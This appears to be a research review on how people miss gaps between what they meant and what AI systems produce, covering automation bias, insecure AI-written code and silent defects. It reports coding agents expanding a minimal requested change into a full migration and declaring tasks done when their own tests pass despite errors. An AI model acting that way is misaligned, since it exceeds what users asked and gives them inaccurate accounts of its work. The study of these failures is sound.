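# Users' limited ability to notice when AI output departs from what they meant

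## What it means for AI output to depart from what a person meant

People ask AI systems to summarise documents, answer questions and write software, then decide whether to use the output. Sometimes they use output that differs from what they had in mind because they did not notice the difference. Researchers in software engineering, psychology and human-computer interaction study how often this happens, when people do notice, and how much time and effort checking takes. Much of their vocabulary comes from earlier research, in the 1980s and 1990s, on process plants and simulated flight.

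Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a fourteen-page lease and asks for a summary of "anything that could cost me money". The reply lists the rent, the deposit, the late payment charge and the tenant's share of repairs, and every figure matches the lease. It omits clause 19, under which a tenant who leaves before the year is out owes three months' rent. This tenant may have to move for work in the spring, but didn't tell the chatbot. The summary reads well, and the tenant signs the lease.

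The tenant's request was one short sentence, but the tenant meant a list complete enough to rely on when signing, including any charge for leaving early. The chatbot's statements were true but fell short of such a list. An *intent gap* is the difference between what a person meant and what the AI's output contains or does, whether or not the output follows the literal request. Checking each line of the summary against the lease would not reveal this gap, because every line is correct. Only a reader who starts from the lease would find the missing clause, and the tenant had hoped to avoid reading it.

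In this case the output also fails the literal request, since an exit penalty plainly could cost money. If the tenant had asked for "the regular costs in this lease", the same list would have matched the request as worded, but the gap would still be there. The term comes from software engineering, where *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses it for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical AI-written program runs and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, which the wording allows, but a user who wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once would expect 1, 3, 4.

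*Intent Signal Theory* (2026) describes the prompt as a carrier of intent, distinct from the intent itself, so an answer can fit the prompt closely and still miss the person's purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) had earlier distinguished an AI that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. Its cautionary example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. Gabriel's "instruction-intention gap" is between a person's words and their purpose, whereas an intent gap is between that purpose and the output, and loose wording is only one of its causes.

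### Four common forms

With the lease, the forms would look like this:

- Wrong content: the summary gives the notice period as one month, and the lease requires three.
- A broken constraint: the tenant asked for half a page in plain English and got three pages of legal terms.
- Something left out: the exit penalty.
- A different goal served: the tenant wanted to decide whether to sign, and got tips for lowering the bills after moving in.

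All of these occur in real use. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sorts failed chatbot conversations into types. In the "confidence trap", the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In the "silent mismatch", the answer serves a goal the user did not have but is plausible enough to pass. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of a broken constraint involving a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands itself to carry out a programming request. A developer wanted a minimal database change, to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Another developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls endlessly.

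The forms can overlap. If the tenant had written "include exit fees", the missing penalty would be both a broken constraint and an omission. The distinction is still useful because the forms probably differ a good deal in how easily people notice them. A reader who asked for half a page and got three can see the problem at a glance. A reader who doubts a wrong notice period can look it up, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to doubt.

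### When the meaning is not settled

So far the tenant has had a definite meaning in mind, but people often do not. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes users who left something open, users who had a specific answer in mind and did not state it, and users for whom no answer exists yet. The tenant with a possible move in the spring had an answer and did not state it. If a tenant has never thought about how long to stay, the summary may not depart from anything that person meant. The same thing happens on a larger scale in programming. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced, so some of what looks like an intent gap in a log is a person finding out what they want.

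People also mean some definite things that they would never think to write down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, describes several layers of a request that the models should attend to. They should interpret the immediate wish "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several. They should also consider the user's final goal, such as getting the whole program to work and not just fixing one bug, and background standards, such as keeping the code in its current programming language. Users might not mention these standards even if asked to spell out their goals, so a longer prompt would not necessarily include them.

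A person's intention is not the right standard for everything. Gabriel points out that intentions can be irrational or misinformed. A tenant who gets exactly the summary they meant may still sign a bad lease, but this is not an intent gap. A more awkward problem is how to measure intent gaps. Lahiri notes that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, so the person who may have missed a departure is also the only judge of whether there was one. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using flaws that hardly anyone could have wanted, such as a security hole or a wrong answer to a factual question. Researchers who work from logs of ordinary use have more difficulty avoiding it.

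### Noticed, unreported, unnoticed

A tenant who spots the missing clause may write back and ask what it costs to leave early, in which case the gap is noticed and reported. If the tenant instead reads clause 19 and closes the chat without mentioning it, the gap is noticed but unreported. The tenant may also sign without knowing that anything is missing. An *unnoticed gap* is one that the user does not recognise when accepting the output, even if they learn of it from a bill eight months later. Noticing a gap takes several steps, starting with looking at the output, and a gap goes unrepaired if nobody notices it.

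A chat log looks the same whether the tenant read clause 19 and closed the chat or signed in ignorance, although these outcomes are very different for the tenant. The term *unreported gap* therefore covers any intent gap that the user gave no sign of noticing, whether or not they noticed it. Potts and Sudhof similarly define an *invisible failure* as a conversation in which something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one type, the "walkaway", the conversation ends without resolution and the user stops engaging, according to the definition reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026). This type can include users who saw that the answer was useless and went elsewhere.

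Much of this silence probably comes from users who noticed the problem and chose not to mention it. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 38,992, or 3.89%, contain any feedback from the user. Many of the others presumably went well enough to need none, so the figure does not measure missed gaps. But some of the people interviewed for the paper described accepting a sub-optimal reply and fixing it by hand. Someone who can make the correction in ten seconds has little to gain from explaining to the chatbot what is wrong. Tang and colleagues leave such cases out of their count because a developer who quietly rejects the agent's code, or edits it directly, leaves no complaint in the chat. Treating every failure without a complaint as unnoticed will therefore overstate how much people miss.

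### Catch rate

When researchers know which outputs are flawed, they can directly measure how often people notice the flaws. The *catch rate* is the share of flawed outputs that people recognise as flawed. It is easily confused with overall accuracy, which is the share of all outputs, sound or flawed, that a person judges correctly. A person can score high on one measure and low on the other.

| Reader | Sound outputs accepted | Flawed outputs caught | Overall accuracy | Catch rate |
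|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 70 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 86% | 80% |
| Trusting | 78 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 86% | 40% |
| Trusting, with a better AI | 95 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 96% | 20% |

The trusting reader misses twelve flawed outputs, compared with four for the wary reader, and catches half as many. But the trusting reader also raises eight fewer false alarms, so both have the same overall accuracy, and a manager who tracked only accuracy would not notice the difference.

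The bottom row shows that few flawed outputs may get through even when the catch rate is low. With the better AI, the reader catches only one of the five flaws, but the four missed are no more than the wary reader missed, and the reader wastes no time on false alarms. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how much damage each of the four does.

### Automation bias before chatbots

The worry that people are poor monitors of capable machines goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, and then ask the operator to watch the automation. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring the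 operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person could, the person cannot check them as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which is why the paper recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An AI summary that omits a clause but still reads fluently gives the reader little sign that anything is missing.

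Psychologists measured this problem in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, uses the term *automation bias* for the tendency to defer to an automated system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. This bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. The tenant who signs without knowing about clause 19 has made an omission error, while a tenant who gives one month's notice because the summary stated the wrong notice period has made a commission error.

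In the main experiment, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, a catch rate of 59%, while students without it missed 0.18, a catch rate of 97%. Yet over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses, 88.67 against 83.68. This is a sharper form of the pattern in the invented table, because accuracy rose while the catch rate fell. On six other events the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

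The students who used the aid estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underestimated its reliability and still missed events it failed to announce, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these results very well. In a second experiment, with 144 students, adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling people that they must verify every directive. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, reports that both experts and novices become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this.

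Students pressing buttons in a simulator are in a different situation from a tenant reading a summary, but the tenant is not obviously better placed to notice an error. The students could settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge that was always right. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that users of generative AI have to evaluate long texts or code that often have no single correct answer to check against, and that AI agents add intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

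## The Stanford experiment on insecure code

An experiment at Stanford University studied security holes in programs, a flaw that hardly any user wants. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave some programmers an AI assistant and others none, then compared the security of the two groups' code. They published the results at a computer security conference in 2023.

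### Five tasks and 47 programmers

Thirty-three people worked with the assistant and 14 without it. The researchers chose this uneven split partly because they also wanted to study how people used the tool. About two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% wrote code professionally. Everyone had up to two hours, could search the web, and knew the problems involved security. The assistant was codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text or code a user typed. It appeared in its own panel, and participants could copy its replies into their code.

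The researchers set six tasks but dropped one, which asked for code to display a user's text in a browser, because its wording was too vague. Two of the researchers read every solution to the other five tasks, listed the security mistakes and ranked them by severity. Two raters then labelled each solution, using "secure" only for those with no security mistakes. They separately scored whether the code worked.

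| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a digital key | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file, but only from one folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name and an age to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group wrote less secure code on every task except the one in C, where none of its secure answers fully completed the task. Some people left out the required commas or just printed the number, which made their programs simpler and gave them fewer chances to make a mistake.

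The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The control group was so small that each person in it accounts for seven percentage points. Direct comparisons found some significant differences, for instance in how many people wrote insecure encryption code. But once the researchers controlled for programming experience, student status and security classes, and corrected for multiple comparisons, no single task showed a significant effect. The pooled result (p = 0.056) narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. On the database task, the paper's text and its results table give different figures for how many control participants left their code open to attack (7% or 21%). The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

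### Why code can work and still be unsafe

The file task asked for a function that opens files in a folder called "/safedir" and refuses all others. One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added the restriction to the prompt and accepted the result. A minimal Python function that behaves as the paper describes has four lines:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
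        return None
    return open(path)
```

The first line names the function and gives it a path, the written address of a file. The second line checks whether the address begins with "/safedir". If it does not, the third line returns nothing and the function stops. Otherwise the fourth line opens the file.

A careful user might test the function and find that "/safedir/notes.txt" opens the notes and "/private/salaries.txt" returns nothing, so the function seems to work. But in a file address, two dots mean "go up one folder", so "/safedir/../private/salaries.txt" leads into the permitted folder, back out, and on to the salaries. This address still begins with "/safedir", so the check on the second line lets it through and the fourth line opens the file.

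The fix is to work out where an address really leads before comparing it with the permitted folder. Perry and colleagues report that the assistant's code often checked the beginning of the address but typically skipped this step. Participants who got it right either already knew the technique or found it by searching the web, which people with an assistant may have done less.

In this case the user had stated the restriction, and the code enforced it for the addresses that most people would think to test. But the user meant that nobody should be able to get at other files, even someone who was trying to.

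### Confidence, trust and reworked prompts

After the tasks, participants rated how secure their answers were. On all five, the assisted group gave higher average ratings than the control group, although its answers were less secure on four. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. The assisted group seems to have suspected fewer flaws even though its answers contained more. One participant, unsure about a property of an encryption key, said "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

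Within the assisted group, the people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less. On the file task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among those whose answers were insecure. For message signing, the ratings were 1.0 and 3.53, but the 1.0 came from the only assisted participant who signed messages securely. The same pattern appeared on every task, which makes it more credible, but it doesn't show that distrust made people careful. Participants gave these ratings after writing the code, so finding mistakes in the assistant's output may have lowered their trust.

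Participants who wrote safer code also tended to put more work into their prompts and into revising the assistant's output. 87% of secure answers involved significant edits to that output. Participants did better when they gave the assistant helper functions to build on, or adjusted its "temperature", a setting that controls how varied the output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted the temperature wrote insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Participants often pasted the assistant's last reply back in as the next prompt, but this was much less common among prompts that led to secure answers. Perry and colleagues note that people who are comfortable with programming tools may both change the settings more and write safer code. Reworking a prompt may therefore be partly a sign of skill.

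### A requirement that people rarely state

All participants in the Stanford experiment knew that the problems were about security, but only 1% of their prompts mentioned security or safety. Professionals do much the same. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched them code with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. None of the engineers put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had described the relevant danger in the interview minutes earlier.

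These engineers clearly had the knowledge. Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, when engineers may be too pressed for time to do it well. Writing a database query by hand requires deciding how to insert the customer's name, which is a natural time to remember that a "name" may contain a malicious command. An engineer who asks an assistant for "a form that saves new customers" may never have to make that decision.

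Like the tenant's exit penalty, security is usually something people want but do not mention, and its absence is also hard to see in ordinary use. Unlike a missing button, which users notice as soon as they need it, a missing restriction makes no difference until somebody attempts what it should have prevented. Many security holes are therefore *silent defects*, flaws that give no outward sign because the code passes the available checks.

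### The smaller effect in "Lost at C"

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found much less harm from AI assistance. Its 58 participants, mostly computer science students, had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, such as ones to add an item or save the list to a file. Half of them had an assistant, which used code-cushman-001, another OpenAI model, and offered short suggestions in grey as they typed.

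Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reviewing the code together. They used a test from medicine that checks whether a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable margin, and set the margin at 10% more severe bugs per line of code than the control group. The assisted group stayed within it for functions that compiled (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the assisted group averaged fewer severe bugs per line than the control group, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). About 63% of the bugs in the assisted group's code came from the students and 36% from the assistant's suggestions. The students had written 60% of that code, so they and the assistant introduced bugs at about the same rate.

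Several differences in design could explain the contrast with the Stanford results. Perry's participants requested answers to unrelated problems and had two hours for all of them, while Sandoval's students got a few lines at a time in a program they could return to for days. Sandoval's students therefore probably had more opportunity to read what they accepted. The programming language matters too, because Perry's own C task also showed no large difference in security, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

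The two studies also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues reported the share of secure answers, whereas Sandoval and colleagues reported bugs relative to the amount of code. Among functions that passed Sandoval's basic tests, the rate of severe bugs was nearly equal, at 2.24 per function with the assistant and 2.14 without. Neither group wrote safe code, but the assisted students finished more functions, so theirs contained more severe bugs in total, 278 compared with 180. *Lost at C* did not compare how confident the two groups were.

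### Later experiments with developers

Two experiments published in 2026 found, like *Lost at C*, that assistance makes little difference to security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build user accounts for a website and to pay attention to security. Some used no AI, some the free version of Google's Gemini, and some the paid version. Among working submissions, the average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, and they were in the opposite direction from Perry's. More experienced programmers scored somewhat higher.

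For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one security task with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and another without it. On the harder task, letting a program read a user's Gmail account with permission, 20 of 22 developers got working code with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. None of the scored solutions was fully secure in either condition. The standard was strict, since merely failing to specify an encryption version was enough to disqualify a solution, but some of the flaws were serious. For example, nobody checked that the server's name matched its certificate, which could let an impostor pose as the server.

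The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two of them deliberately raised it with Copilot. Afterwards, they said whether they believed they had solved each task securely. They disagreed that they had for three of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and eight of the 44 done without it, which gives catch rates of roughly 7% and 18%. The difference is not statistically significant, and the rates are rough because a neutral answer counts as a miss and the researchers did not score code that failed to run. Still, most of these professionals seem to have missed problems in their code whether or not an AI had helped to write it.

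### What current coding agents write

The models in the 2022 experiments were far weaker than today's, and users now hand whole tasks to coding agents. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested six of these agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the code around each vulnerability, from a single function to a large part of a project, and asked the agent to write it again. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a real attack succeeded against it.

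The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code on about 89% of tasks and code that was also secure on about 25%, so roughly 72% of its working solutions failed the security tests. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had reported exploitable flaws in more than 70% of earlier agents' working code.

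Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had already made a mistake, and they favoured difficult cases, so their failure rates don't apply to everyday code. Other tests give milder results. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), from a company that sells software security products, reports that the average pass rate across more than 100 models is 56% and has not improved. The best of the 11 newest models passed 68%. None of these tests involved users, so they measure how many flaws an agent produces, not how many a person would catch.

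The code already in a project also affects what an agent writes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. Across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. A developer who asks for one new function may therefore get a vulnerability copied from elsewhere in the project without knowing the original exists.

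When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they could often recognise a problem they had not avoided while writing. Wu and colleagues reran four agents with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of tasks with working and secure results rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of them, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best result with the added sentence, 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, still left more than half of the tasks without a working and secure solution.

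How much a reminder helps depends on the kind of flaw. Without one, the agents wrote working and secure code on 34.3% of tasks about memory safety, where the defence is often a local check, such as confirming that a text fits the space reserved for it. On tasks where the danger was revealing information that the program should withhold, they succeeded on 0.7%. The reminder brought three of the agents to about 50% on memory safety but barely helped on the tasks about withholding information. An agent can often work out from the code how much space a text has, but it may have no way to tell which customer details the owner wants to keep private, and a request to "be secure" does not include that information.

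## A coding agent whose flawed code passes the tests

People in the security experiments rarely asked for secure code, so it is not very surprising that they often failed to check for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a situation that should be easier, in which participants had every requirement in writing and knew that the tests were incomplete. On some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which participants fixed in 28 of 71 cases.

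### Six tasks and an incomplete set of tests

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One said they checked an AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said they rarely looked at what a coding agent was doing unless the result didn't work. If people look closely only after something fails, they are likely to miss flaws that cause no visible failure.

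The main experiment had thirty-six participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers. For each of six short tasks, they received a written brief and asked a coding agent to write one function. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They could submit a function only after it passed a set of automatic tests whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality, and that passing did not guarantee that the code met every requirement or handled unusual inputs.

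The agent's first version was correct on two of the six tasks. On two others it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement in the brief but still passed the tests. On the remaining two it failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks, with one task of each kind per round, in the same order both times. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had actually performed.

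One person did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which is why there are 71 results and not 72.

### A billing function that ignores refunds

In the billing task, participants asked the agent for a function that works out a total for each member of a club. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge leaves it alone. The flawed version treated refunds like cancellations. A short function with the same flaw looks like this:

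```python
def totals(charges):
    owed = {}
    for member, amount, status in charges:
        if status == "approved":
            owed[member] = owed.get(member, 0) + amount
    return owed
```

The third line loops over the charges, the fourth selects the approved ones, and the fifth adds each of those to the member's total. Cancelled charges correctly have no effect on the total, but refunds have no effect either, because nothing in the function subtracts them.

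| Charges for one member | Correct total | Total from the flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| 40 approved | 40 | 40 |
| 40 approved, 15 cancelled | 40 | 40 |
| 40 approved, 10 refunded | 30 | 40 |
| 40 approved, 40 refunded | 0 | 40 |

Somebody who tried the first two cases would have run a sensible test and learned nothing about the defect. A test can reveal the flaw only if it includes a refund. An equal refund reveals it most plainly, because the answer should obviously be zero. With a refund of 10, the tester has to work out that the total should be 30 to see that 40 is wrong. Reading the code would also reveal the flaw, if the reader looked for the place where it handles refunds.

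Billing turned out to be the easiest of the six defects.

| Task | What the flawed code did | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment status | Kept a machine's first-listed reading, even if another was more recent | 4 of 12 |
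| Attendance | Recorded a member in only one class, even if they attended several | 3 of 12 |
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes in the same room | 1 of 12 |

The class-times defect was a single-character error. The code compared times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it merged a class ending at ten and another starting at ten into one long class. To find this by testing, a participant had to think of trying two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends. The billing brief, by contrast, named refunds as one of three kinds of charge, which may have prompted people to test a refund.

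Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose and is not an estimate of how often programmers fix silent defects in general. The record of what people did before they handed in flawed code is more useful.

### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake's team went through participants' messages to the agent, the examples they ran and their edits, and worked out how far each attempt got.

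| Step reached | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

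Participants relied on the required tests alone in only six cases, so simple neglect explains little. In 23 cases they did only generic extra checks, such as rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In five more they tested a real risk but the wrong one, as someone would by testing a cancelled charge but not a refund.

Another five times, participants produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In four cases they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants therefore caught the defect at least 42% of the time (30 of 71), slightly more often than they fixed it. The two remaining repairs came from outside this sequence, at least one of them from someone who read the code and edited it directly.

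For 29 of the 43 defects they did not fix, participants never tried a check aimed at the task's own requirements. When they had the evidence, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases. Most of the trouble came earlier, in working out what might be wrong. One participant said of the supplied example and the required tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the example did not mix upper and lower case, tested mixed case, and found the defect.

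Some participants also asked the agent to handle the edge cases or write the tests. That can help, since the agents in the security research often found flaws in their own code when asked to look. But it is a weak substitute for knowing what to test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave AI models finished code and asked whether it was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

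### Confidence, effort and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 unfixed defects they chose 4 or 5, so most of these were unnoticed gaps in the full sense. Participants who had fixed the defect were only slightly more confident than those who had not, averaging 4.30 compared with 4.12 in round one and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in round two. Average confidence was 4.08 on class times, where 11 of 12 people left the defect in place, and 3.83 on class tags, where half fixed it.

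A person who checks until they feel confident would therefore have stopped too early in most of these cases. Participants still had some sense of how well they had checked. They also rated how thoroughly they had evaluated the agent's work, and among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was on average 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, since some people give higher marks than others.

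Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, and somebody who has just found a bug has good reason to feel thorough, so neither result shows that more effort would have exposed the other defects. On the successful tasks, participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but found no reliable sign of success in either.

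Programming skill seems to have helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these gaps are rough estimates. People who often delegated multi-step work to an AI agent did not do detectably better than people who seldom did, and they were no more thorough. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. This experiment showed no sign of that, but the effect could easily go undetected in a single session with 36 people.

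### After feedback and after a visible failure

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in round one and 51% in round two. They did extra checking just as often in both rounds, but in round two it more often led them to recognise and fix the defect. They improved most clearly at understanding the evidence. When they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in round one and 19 of 20 in round two. The increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the increases in relevant checks and in evidence produced were not.

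Feedback is one likely reason for the improvement. A participant who learned that one of their first three solutions had failed began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked the rest more carefully. Practice with the interface may also have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Either way, the improvement is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work, where nobody grades the code a developer has just accepted. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, even though participants had just seen their results.

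A visible failure could in principle have a similar effect, by reminding people that the agent makes mistakes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose code had failed the tests, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more alert but that the effect may wear off after a single success. They call the evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects, so fading alertness should have returned the rate to about 39% and cannot easily explain a fall to 9%. All 11 of those tasks also came from just six people, whose ability or luck could account for much of the result. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come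 first in the round.

Other features of the experiment could have made flaws easier or harder to notice than in real work. The functions were short enough to read in full, which is rarely true of an agent's work on a large project. But participants had no stake in the code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. They might have tested a real billing system more carefully.

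### Defects that nobody planted

The researchers planted their defects, but coding agents also produce many on their own. SWE-bench Verified, a common measure of these agents, is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stricter tests on 11,041 passing solutions from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, almost one in five.

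One problem required passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. A password might be stored as a number, so the code has to convert it first. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, and 25 solutions without the conversion passed them. As with the billing defect, the tests covered only the inputs someone had thought to include, but this example comes from a real project.

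The leading agents in that comparison date from 2025. Newer ones still submit wrong work as finished, though less often on single requests. Cuadron and Gupta's test draws 5,600 requests from the histories of 140 projects, and the ten models they tried include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents completed about 95% of requests in isolation, but between 66% and 84%, depending on the model, when each request built on the code left by earlier ones. They typically declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build a software feature in stages. In 94.9% of the stages after a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

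An outside signal that something is wrong helps agents somewhat, as visibly failing tests helped the people in *Looks Fine to Me*. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when they were told only that verification had failed and were given one chance at a repair. They fixed between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test.

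Nobody reviewed the agents' work in these experiments, so they don't show how much a person would have noticed. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, offers some encouraging evidence on this. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They knew the code had passed automatic tests. They were also strict with human work, accepting only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Even after the study adjusted for this strictness, they would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written code. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not solve the problem.

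So some reviewers still notice flaws in code that passes its tests. These maintainers knew the projects well and were paid to review, with a bonus for good reviews, so their situation was very different from that of a developer glancing at a result between meetings. METR also had no separate record of which changes were flawed, so its figures can't show what share of them the maintainers caught. The AI models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would.

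### Judging the test instead of the code

If the supplied tests are too weak, a developer can ask an AI to write better ones and review those instead of the code, which is longer. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests no longer give independent evidence. An agent that overlooks refunds when writing a billing function may overlook them again when writing its tests. The approach then depends on whether the developer can tell a good test from a bad one.

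Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, could tell if AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition a function's result must meet, and raises an error if the result doesn't meet it. Participants saw each assertion with a short function and a description of what the function should do. Half of the assertions were wrong, meaning they would raise an error on a correct result.

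Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and recognised 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate a coin toss would give. They could tell the two apart to some extent, since they accepted correct assertions noticeably more often than incorrect ones. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. The study addressed a different question from *Looks Fine to Me* and used different participants, so it adds weight to the finding that confidence is a poor guide to whether checking has worked.

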